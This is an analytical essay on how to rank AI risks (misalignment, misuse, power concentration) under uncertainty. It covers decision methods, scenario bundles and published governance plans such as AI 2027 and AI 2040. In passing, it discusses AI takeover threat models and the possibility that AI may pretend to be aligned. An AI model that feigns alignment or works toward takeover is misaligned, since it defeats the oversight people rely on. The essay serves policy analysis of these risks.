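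Minimax regret gives the same answer here as weighting the bundles equally, although it seems to avoid probabilities. Misalignment risk is 0.054 higher than misuse risk in one bundle and 0.030 lower in the other, and both methods compare those two differences. Someone who gives the worried worldview only a 10 percent chance would get average risks of 0.017 for misalignment and 0.038 for misuse, but under minimax regret they would still work on misalignment.

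The answer also depends on which bundles the analyst includes. One mixed bundle combines easy alignment, fast takeoff, weak states and high misuse potential. Its misuse risk is 0.132 and its misalignment risk is 0.030, so working on misalignment has a regret of 0.102. If the analyst adds this bundle to the other two, working on misuse becomes the choice with the smallest maximum regret, however unlikely the new bundle is. Misuse also has the smaller maximum regret across all 81 combinations, at 0.090 compared with 0.126 for misalignment. I would use regret to see what each choice puts at stake, not to settle the ranking.

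### Belief and Plausibility instead of one probability

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) offers a middle way between exact weights and no weights. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a single probability does not distinguish randomness from ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so your Belief in a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so its Plausibility is 4/6. If asked for a single probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

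Belief, as a technical term, is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them represents ignorance. Lohn notes that the worried camp's 25 percent chance of catastrophe could mean a Belief of 0.25 and a Plausibility of 0.25, or a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997. The worried and sceptical camps might even have equal Belief in a catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it. Lohn suggests that policymakers find out by also asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side.

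For a choice between bundles, this can show whether the evidence settles the ranking. Misalignment ranks first if the worried worldview deserves more than about 36 percent of the weight. Suppose a funder thinks the evidence supports the worried worldview to a degree of 0.3 and the unworried one to a degree of 0.2, with 0.5 left as ignorance. The weight on the worried worldview could then be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent, so the ranking is unsettled. If support for the worried worldview rose to 0.4, misalignment would rank first however the funder divided the rest.

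Lohn warns that Belief and Plausibility aren't always limits on a probability, particularly when an analyst combines experts who disagree. The combined Belief also depends on how the experts view the remaining possibilities and on which rule is used to combine them. If two experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief in a catastrophe is 0.32. If they are instead 85 and 80 percent certain of safety, it is 0.042 under one common rule and 0.03 under another. Lohn acknowledges that Belief and Plausibility are as hard to elicit accurately as probabilities, and that analysts have had less practice with them.

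*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses words rather than numbers to rate how plausible it is that AI has particular properties relevant to loss of control. The ratings are based on the quality of the evidence for and against each property, and none is stronger than "weakly plausible". These ratings avoid overstating thin evidence, but a funder can't use them to tell whether a worldview passes the 36 percent mark.

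### Vivid stories and the conjunction fallacy

A detailed scenario can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail can only make it less likely. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion was only one way relations could break down.

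In 2008, a central criticism Granger Morgan and David Keith made of climate and energy scenarios was that detailed storylines make people overconfident, because people give too much weight to the futures they have read about and too little to those without a story.

Kilian and colleagues' method contains a similar error. They gave AGI a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff 0.55, then averaged them to get 0.53 for the pair. If these are probabilities, the chance of both can't exceed 0.51, and would be 0.28 if the two were independent.

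Defenders of scenarios often reply that scenarios are tests, not forecasts. The Centre for Future Generations considered assigning likelihoods but decided against it, so that policymakers would take each possibility seriously. The defence is fair when the aim is to find weaknesses in a plan. It is less convincing when someone has to set priorities, because readers who aren't given probabilities will supply their own, probably influenced by how good the story is.

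A better remedy is to judge likelihood separately from the story. The analyst can ask for the probability of each assumption given the previous ones, and check that no bundle is rated more likely than its least likely part. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026), judges score each simulated scenario for severity, number of people affected and plausibility. Their instructions are to give high plausibility scores only to scenarios that fit observed trends, and middling scores to coherent scenarios that need several optimistic assumptions. Crowd forecasts could also provide outside estimates of how likely each part of a scenario is. RAND and the forecasting website Metaculus combine such forecasts with scenario planning in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*.

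### Missing mixtures and caricatures

Two bundles of assumptions leave out many reasonable views, and analysts sometimes drop a mixed combination for convenience. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful AI models are freely available but nobody misuses them on a large scale. It considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to limit the number of scenarios, though it did not think the omitted futures unlikely. The omission is reasonable for a briefing but would bias a ranking of risks towards misuse. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that AI scenarios should branch according to how society reacts, but acknowledges that it offers no systematic procedure for building them.

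The analyst can check whether the missing mixtures matter by running every bundle the consistency table allows. Misuse ranks first in nine of the ten, and misalignment ranks first only in the worried bundle. Misuse may still be the wrong priority, because the worried bundle may be more likely than the other nine combined. But testing only the worried and unworried bundles would make opinion look evenly split between the two risks, because each risk would rank first once. A good rule is to keep any mixture that some informed people believe and that changes the ranking.

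Bundles can also caricature the views they represent. A worried analyst might write an unworried bundle in which powerful AI never arrives, even though the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration gave it a 90 percent chance of arriving by 2100. The obvious remedy is to let people who hold a worldview write or correct its bundle, though people within the same camp will still differ.

### Finding which belief changed the ranking

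When all the beliefs change at once, the analyst can't tell which one changed the result. To find out, the analyst can start from each bundle and change one belief at a time. In the invented example, this means giving one belief in the worried bundle its unworried value, then doing the reverse for the unworried bundle. Misuse potential is 0.16 in both bundles, so swapping it would change nothing, and the analyst tries 0.10 and 0.22 instead.

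| Belief changed | Largest risk, starting from worried | Largest risk, starting from unworried |
|---|---|---|
| None | Misalignment | Misuse |
| Alignment difficulty | Misuse | Misuse |
| Takeoff speed | Misuse | Power concentration |
| State competence | Misalignment | Misuse |
| Misuse potential | Misalignment | Misuse |

Misalignment ranks first in the worried worldview only because that worldview assumes both that alignment is hard and that takeoff is fast. Changing either assumption puts misuse first, so someone who shares the rest of the worldview but thinks alignment is easy should work on misuse. Changing the assumption about state competence doesn't change which risk ranks first in either worldview, although assuming competent states would cut misalignment risk in the worried one from 0.150 to 0.050.

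The exercise takes 12 runs, only three more than one-way analysis around the central values. The Centre for Future Generations did something similar without numbers. Within its storyline of rivalry between the United States and China, it asked whether freely available models or a reliable alignment method would change the policy implications, and it kept a separate scenario only if they would.

Changing part of a bundle can still produce an unlikely combination of assumptions. Power concentration ranks first in the table when takeoff is fast and states stay competent, but that pair scored only 1 for consistency. If states also become weak, misuse risk rises to 0.096 while power concentration stays at 0.0675, so misuse ranks first again.

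## Have analyses by scenario led to different AI priorities?

Several writers recommend different AI priorities for different combinations of beliefs. Most compare strategies for governments and companies instead of ranking misalignment, misuse and power concentration, but a writer's choice of strategy usually shows which risk they fear most. In most of these cases, changing one belief is enough to change the recommendation, though the new recommendation often depends on a second belief.

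### Three strategies for governments

Martin, Bullock and Katzke (2024), in *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, compare three strategies:

- cooperative development, in which laws and international agreements help careful developers stay ahead, and several of them build AI that defends against attacks
- strategic advantage, in which the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to build aligned AI first
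- a global moratorium, in which countries halt the most advanced AI development until alignment research and governance catch up.

The comparison depends on alignment difficulty and on timelines. Timelines here means how long it will take to build AI that can replace a human remote worker at any economically or scientifically relevant task. Alignment difficulty runs from level 1 to 10. At levels 1 to 3, current techniques such as training on human feedback are enough. At levels 4 to 7, developers need methods that are still experimental. At levels 8 to 10, alignment requires fundamentally new methods or is impossible.

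Martin and colleagues present their preferences as a heat map, which has these main regions.

| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (1–3) | Strategic advantage, with a stronger case for a moratorium if the wait is only two or three years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate (4–7) | Strategic advantage or a moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger oversight, or strategic advantage around levels 5 and 6 | Cooperative development |
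| Hard (8–10) | Moratorium | Moratorium, especially if the wait is under ten years | Cooperative development |

If alignment is easy and there is plenty of time, ordinary laws can develop along with the technology, and society can adopt defences before it needs them. If alignment is easy but time is short, countries are more likely to race, and malicious people may get powerful AI before anyone has prepared. A single well-protected project could then be safer than many.

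If alignment is moderately difficult, the situation is harder to judge because AI may pretend to be aligned. With decades to go, scientists can learn to detect this pretense. With 5 to 20 years, ordinary technology regulation may not be enough, but governments still have time to design something better. With less than five years, they may have to choose between a central project and a halt.

Martin and colleagues describe progress as a "suicide race" if alignment is hard and time is short, because whoever wins, nobody can control the result. But if alignment is hard and AI is decades away, researchers may find a safer kind of AI, and campaigning for a moratorium now could use up political support too early.

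An analyst who starts in the middle of the table and changes one belief at a time looks at five of the nine cells. All three strategies appear in those five, so this method doesn't make one strategy look more robust than it is. But it skips the corners and could mislead the analyst about them. The preferred strategy for hard alignment and middle timelines is a moratorium, so the analyst might expect the same for hard alignment and long timelines, where Martin and colleagues prefer cooperative development.

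How much each combination of alignment difficulty and timeline length matters depends on how the two beliefs are linked. Suppose someone considers only the extremes, and thinks alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard and timelines are equally likely to be short or long. The next table shows how likely each strategy is to be the preferred one.

| Link between the beliefs | Cooperative development | Strategic advantage | Moratorium |
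|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Hard alignment always goes with short timelines | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Hard alignment always goes with long timelines | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Each belief has the same probability in every row, and cooperative development always gets half the weight. But the link between the beliefs determines whether the main alternative is a moratorium or a race, which are nearly opposite policies.

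### What the heat map assumes

The heat map is for someone who starts out roughly indifferent between the three strategies. Martin and colleagues call this indifference unrealistic and don't share it. They think governments are most likely to adopt cooperative development, followed by strategic advantage and then a moratorium, and that cooperative development carries the fewest risks of its own. They set these views aside to isolate the effect of alignment difficulty and timelines.

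So the map shows how the two beliefs should shift someone's views, but not what that person should conclude. Someone who expects strategic advantage to cause a world war should object to it less if alignment is easy and time is short, but might still reject it in every cell of the map.

Takeoff speed and the offence-defence balance (how easy it is to cause destruction with AI compared with preventing it) don't have their own axes. Martin and colleagues argue that both follow from the main beliefs to some extent. Longer timelines usually mean a slower takeoff. Shorter timelines favour attackers, because a whole society has to adopt a defence, while a single attacker needs only a working weapon. Attackers also have an advantage if alignment is hard, because defenders can't rely on their own AI and misaligned systems add to the threat.

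This is a mild form of bundling, since anyone who picks a column also picks a likely takeoff speed. Bundling keeps the map readable but makes double counting easy. Martin and colleagues already give misuse as a reason to prefer strategic advantage when time is short. A reader who starts from that column and then moves further towards strategic advantage because attackers have an advantage over defenders may be counting the same danger twice.

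The links also have exceptions. When asked what it would expect if AGI arrived only in 2035, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, thought a slow takeoff more likely, which fits the correlation. But it also described a future in which language models stall and a new kind of AI replaces them a few years later, with a takeoff that could be "almost arbitrarily fast". That future, which resembles Byrnes's, combines longer timelines with a fast takeoff.

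The link between alignment being hard and attackers being strong is more doubtful, because attackers also need AI that obeys them. An analyst who accepted the link without question might prepare for misuse in the wrong scenarios.

### Why uncertainty favours a moratorium

Each cell of the heat map shows the preferred strategy for someone who knows how hard alignment is and how much time remains. A critic objected that a moratorium is better even if hard alignment is only modestly likely, because misalignment would do so much more harm than delay. A co-author agreed that a calculation with full probability distributions would probably favour a moratorium more than the map does, especially for someone who gives substantial weight to hard alignment or short timelines.

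For example, suppose cooperative development leads to no loss if alignment is easy and a loss of 100 if it is hard, while a successful moratorium leads to a loss of 10 either way. If the chance of hard alignment is 20 percent, cooperative development is better in the more likely case, but its average loss is 20, twice that of the moratorium.

The author also warned that a moratorium that only half succeeds could be the worst outcome, because careful developers might lose their lead and have no defences ready when somebody else builds dangerous AI. Suppose a failed moratorium does 30 units of harm if alignment is easy and 100 if it is hard. With a 20 percent chance of hard alignment, the average harm from failure is 44, so a moratorium is worth trying only if it has at least a 71 percent chance of success. With a 50 percent chance of hard alignment, that threshold falls to 27 percent.

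The choice therefore also depends on state competence. The next table uses the same costs.

| Chance that alignment is hard | Chance that a moratorium succeeds | Average cost of cooperative development | Average cost of trying a moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 50 | 54.0 |
| 20% | 60% | 20 | 23.6 |
| 50% | 60% | 50 | 32.0 |
| 20% | 20% | 20 | 37.2 |

The first row is a worried worldview, in which alignment is probably hard and governments are weak. The second row is an unworried one. Cooperative development is better in both, so an analyst who tested only these two worldviews would conclude that it is robust. But a person who thinks alignment may well be hard and also trusts governments should prefer a moratorium. In this example, changing one belief in the worried worldview reveals an exception that comparing the two worldviews misses. Worry about alignment can also favor a moratorium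 while distrust of governments counts against it, so the people who most want a moratorium may be the least confident that it would work.

Another way to compare strategies is to count the conditions each needs to succeed. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher that considers four possible futures and what success would require in each. Barnett and Scher prefer building the means to halt AI development and then using them, a strategy that depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways.

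Counting a plan's conditions is a sensible start, but it matters more how likely the conditions are and how closely they are linked. A plan that depends on three independent conditions, each 60 percent likely, has about a 22 percent chance of success, slightly better than a plan that depends on a single condition that is 20 percent likely. If the three conditions always occur together, the chance rises to 60 percent. Competent governments might meet several conditions at once, so a plan with many conditions may be more realistic than it looks.

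### Plans for different levels of political will

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorted plans for avoiding an AI takeover by how much political will they need. His estimates of takeover risk ranged from 7 percent under plan A, which needs the most will, to 75 percent under plan E, which needs the least.

Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, describes a similar set of four:

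- Plan A is a verified international agreement, chiefly between the United States and China, to slow AI development.
- Plan B has no strong agreement, but the US government helps American developers build a lead of at least a year and then spend it on alignment research.
- Plan C leaves the race to companies, at least one of which is somewhat concerned about alignment and tries to gain time to work on it.
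- Plan D is a race in which the leading company is not concerned, though a handful of its employees are.

Greenblatt concluded that effort should go mainly to plans C and D, because the world is likely to end up in one of them and much of the risk would remain. This can be right even though plan A is far safer, because good preparation for plan A achieves nothing if no government wants it. Under a careless company, a few concerned employees may badly need techniques that require few resources and are ready to use.

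Marsh also considers plans C and D the most likely and plan A the least, but concludes instead that the priority is to move the world towards plans A and B by helping the US government understand AI and prepare for a deal with China. Marsh thinks existential risk is "at least half as likely" under plan A as under plan B, apparently meaning at most half as likely, and considers plans C and D worse than plan B.

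The two conclusions differ over what extra effort can achieve. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a world with high political will, where takeover risk is 10 percent, and a 90 percent chance of a world with low will, where it is 50 percent. The total risk is 46 percent. Research that lowers the risk in the low-will world from 50 to 45 percent cuts the total by 4.5 percentage points. Advocacy that raises the chance of the high-will world from 10 to 15 percent cuts it by only 2 points. To match the research, advocacy would have to raise that chance to about 21 percent.

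People who agree about alignment and takeoff can therefore have different priorities solely because they disagree about how far anyone can move governments. One-way analysis would show this clearly. It would be less reliable if political will depended on alignment difficulty, as it might if obvious alignment failures frightened governments into acting. Political will would then be greater in worlds where alignment is hard, and research prepared for careless companies would be less useful there than it seems.

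The balance between risks also differs across Marsh's scenarios. In plans C and D, the main fear is that a company will rush to build a misaligned superintelligence. Plan B brings in the government, but Marsh thinks it concentrates power much more than plan A does, because leaders can claim that national security requires exclusive access to the best AI. So moving from C to B might reduce misalignment risk but increase the risk of power concentration. Moving on to plan A should reduce both.

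This approach led Marsh to recommend some policies and doubt others. Marsh supports a register of AI chips, and equipment that would let data centres run only approved models and not train new ones. Both would help countries verify a deal, and Marsh sees few drawbacks to preparing for one under any of the four plans. Measures that strengthen the US position in a race, such as export controls, are harder to judge. If the United States wants a deal, they might push a reluctant China to negotiate. But if both countries already want one, making a race safer for the United States could reduce its reason to compromise. Here, changing only the assumption about China's attitude can change whether the policy helps.

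### AI 2040 and what it assumes about states

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in 2026, is a detailed story in which plan A succeeds. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, decisive action by the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the deal as a verified ban on runaway intelligence explosions. The two countries use the extra decade to solve alignment, spread the power of AI widely and keep their choices reversible. Even with the slowdown, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

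AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, ended in human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. The newer story has largely the same outlook, in which superintelligence is close and dangerous, but its governments act much more effectively. Changing little more than one belief, from low to high state competence, is enough to change the outcome.

The test is reasonable because the story is meant to show what a particular course of action would achieve. But that course of action is demanding. State leaders have to recognise the danger within a few years, agree with a rival, check that the rival keeps its word, and maintain the agreement for about a decade. They also have to resist using their control over AI for themselves.

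A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that these changes could happen without others. In the story, American leaders adopt the AI safety community's view of AI and China by 2028. The reader argued that a government that convinced of the danger would be unlikely to leave superintelligence to private companies, and might use existing emergency powers to take them over. The story doesn't include this possibility. If the reader is right, the assumption that makes a deal possible also makes power concentration more likely, so an analyst can't change the assumption about state competence without also changing the risk of power concentration.

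Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten raised a related concern, that somebody would have to decide how fast AI may progress and could use that power to create shortages and profit from them. One reader compared solving AI by concentrating political power to burning down a house to unclog the sink. This ranking of risks comes from a single belief, that powerful politicians are more dangerous than powerful AI. Someone who holds that belief could agree with the AI Futures Project about everything else.

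The AI Futures Project says it would recommend much the same policies if takeoff were slow or timelines were longer, because it wants the plan to work under different assumptions about both. This is plausible for chip registers and communication with China, which require little sacrifice. It is less convincing for the slowdown. If AI would have improved gradually anyway, slowing it delays medical and economic benefits and gives governments new powers for little gain in safety. Several readers said they wanted to see how the plan should change if AI's ability to improve itself stalled.

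One sceptic of superintelligence on Astral Codex Ten proposed a compromise, which was to support an international agreement once any of three things happens:

- AI pushes annual economic growth above 10 percent
- AI pushes unemployment above 20 percent
- AI causes security threats far worse than those seen so far.

The sceptic argued that people who expect a fast takeoff should accept this, because they expect at least one of these to happen anyway. The proposal lets people act together without agreeing on a worldview, but it asks those who think waiting is most dangerous to wait. It works only if the warning comes early enough, and in a very fast takeoff, a company could develop superintelligence before AI has had much effect on growth or jobs. Marsh also warns that delay makes a deal harder to verify, because there will be more chips to track and China will make more of its own.

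### Superintelligence or normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, offers a very different worldview from AI 2027. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They reject treating AI as a separate species that may become superintelligent and act on its own.

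Narayanan and Kapoor also have different priorities. In a passage that a reader quoted on Astral Codex Ten, they say they worry more about people using AI for terrorism, cyberwarfare, attacks on democracy and business practices that increase inequality. Their main answer is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

According to the passage, the two worldviews are also hard to combine because a policy that reduces risk under one can increase it under the other. Nonproliferation, which restricts who can have powerful AI, might help to contain a superintelligence. But it also puts AI in fewer hands, which makes it more dangerous if it is a normal technology. Making AI widely available spreads power and helps people build defences, but could release a superintelligence that nobody can control. Only some measures, such as greater transparency, help under both worldviews.

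A funder who can't choose between worldviews can divide a budget between them, but a government can't both restrict an AI model and let everyone download the same model. The government may therefore have to decide which worldview is more likely, or which mistake would be worse.

People with different worldviews disagree much more about the value of preventing catastrophe than about the value of other work. In the adversarial collaboration, the worried camp ended with a median risk estimate of 20 percent and the sceptics with 0.12 percent, so work that prevents a fixed share of existential catastrophes is about 167 times as valuable by the worried camp's estimate as by the sceptics'. Work that is useful only if there is no catastrophe, such as reducing inequality, is worth about 80 percent as much to the worried camp as to the sceptics. So a worried person can agree with a sceptic about how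 valuable resilience is and still rank alignment far above it.

Someone who sees AI as a normal technology may have to change several beliefs to support nonproliferation. If alignment became harder but nothing else changed, slow adoption would still give people time to catch faulty systems. If AI improved faster but stayed obedient, the risks of misuse and concentrated power would grow, but restricting AI to a few companies could concentrate power further. The case for containing a superintelligence is strongest when AI is both hard to control and quick to become powerful.

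But AI 2027 and *AI as Normal Technology* already agree on part of this. In a later joint statement, people from both sides said that alignment is unsolved and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also wanted AI companies to be more transparent and governments to be able to follow what the companies are doing. Both sides therefore accept much of the same reasoning about what strong AGI would mean, and disagree mainly about how soon it will arrive. Evidence about timing could change Narayanan and Kapoor's priorities without converting them to the rest of the AI 2027 worldview.

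### Combining beliefs that usually come apart

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a third worldview and announces STABL, a research organisation that will pursue it. The paper charts views about AI on two axes, which show how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take bottlenecks, such as regulations, professional habits and the slow pace at which organisations change.

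They think most people take one of these seriously and neglect the other. Technological determinists expect superintelligence to remove every bottleneck. Many heads of AI companies hold this view, but so do some of the industry's strongest critics, who therefore focus on slowing AI down. People with the opposite view treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine to show the difference. A determinist may predict that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases. An opponent replies that drugs must still go through clinical trials, which take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the reply but ask how trials could become faster, for example by replacing some tests with computer simulations.

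They apply similar reasoning to risk. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. They want many kinds of defence, of which alignment is only one, and say resilience is the most neglected and must become central.

Analysts who tested only the two familiar worldviews would miss this position, because it takes one belief from each. One-way analysis would find it if it started from either worldview instead of from average beliefs. A determinist who starts to take bottlenecks seriously arrives at this position, and so does a defender of existing institutions who comes to see AI as transformative. Changing that one belief gives each of them a new reason to reform institutions.

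The case for putting resilience first also depends on assumptions outside the two axes. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is why they look beyond alignment and nonproliferation. Someone in the same quadrant who thought governments could keep such models out of most people's hands might put nonproliferation first. Kapoor and colleagues also base their argument partly on resilience being neglected. A field with little funding can be the best place for more money even if it addresses a smaller risk, so they can put resilience first without thinking misuse is more likely than misalignment.

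Their view of how well AI can do research can be tested. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. Better results would make a fast takeoff more likely, but would not by themselves show that hospitals, courts or governments could change any faster. The argument for building resilience could still hold, though there would be less time to do so.

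The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) also recommends resilience. Its *Advanced AI possible futures* has five main scenarios, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether progress speeds up as AI automates AI research or levels off, and in whether one actor or many control advanced AI. One lesson is that open models encourage innovation and prevent power from concentrating, but require strong defences against misuse.

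This agreement supports resilience less than it may seem to, because the centre left out futures with open models but little misuse, where resilience would matter less. The lesson about openness also depends on who controls AI. If one actor already controls all the advanced models, defences against attacks by ordinary users do little to limit that actor's power.

### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have ranked misalignment, misuse and power concentration using both one-way analysis and whole worldviews on the same data. The heat map comes closest, because the same three people judged every combination. But it compares strategies instead of risks, and shows preferences without the scores needed to calculate how much each belief contributes.

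Comparing essays by different writers can't fill the gap, because the writers disagree about values as well as facts. Narayanan and Kapoor give weight to inequality, for example, and someone who shared all their predictions but cared only about human extinction might still put misalignment first. Each writer also chose their own beliefs and recommendations. A person who already favours open AI models may find it easier to believe that superintelligence is far away, in which case the priority would explain the belief.
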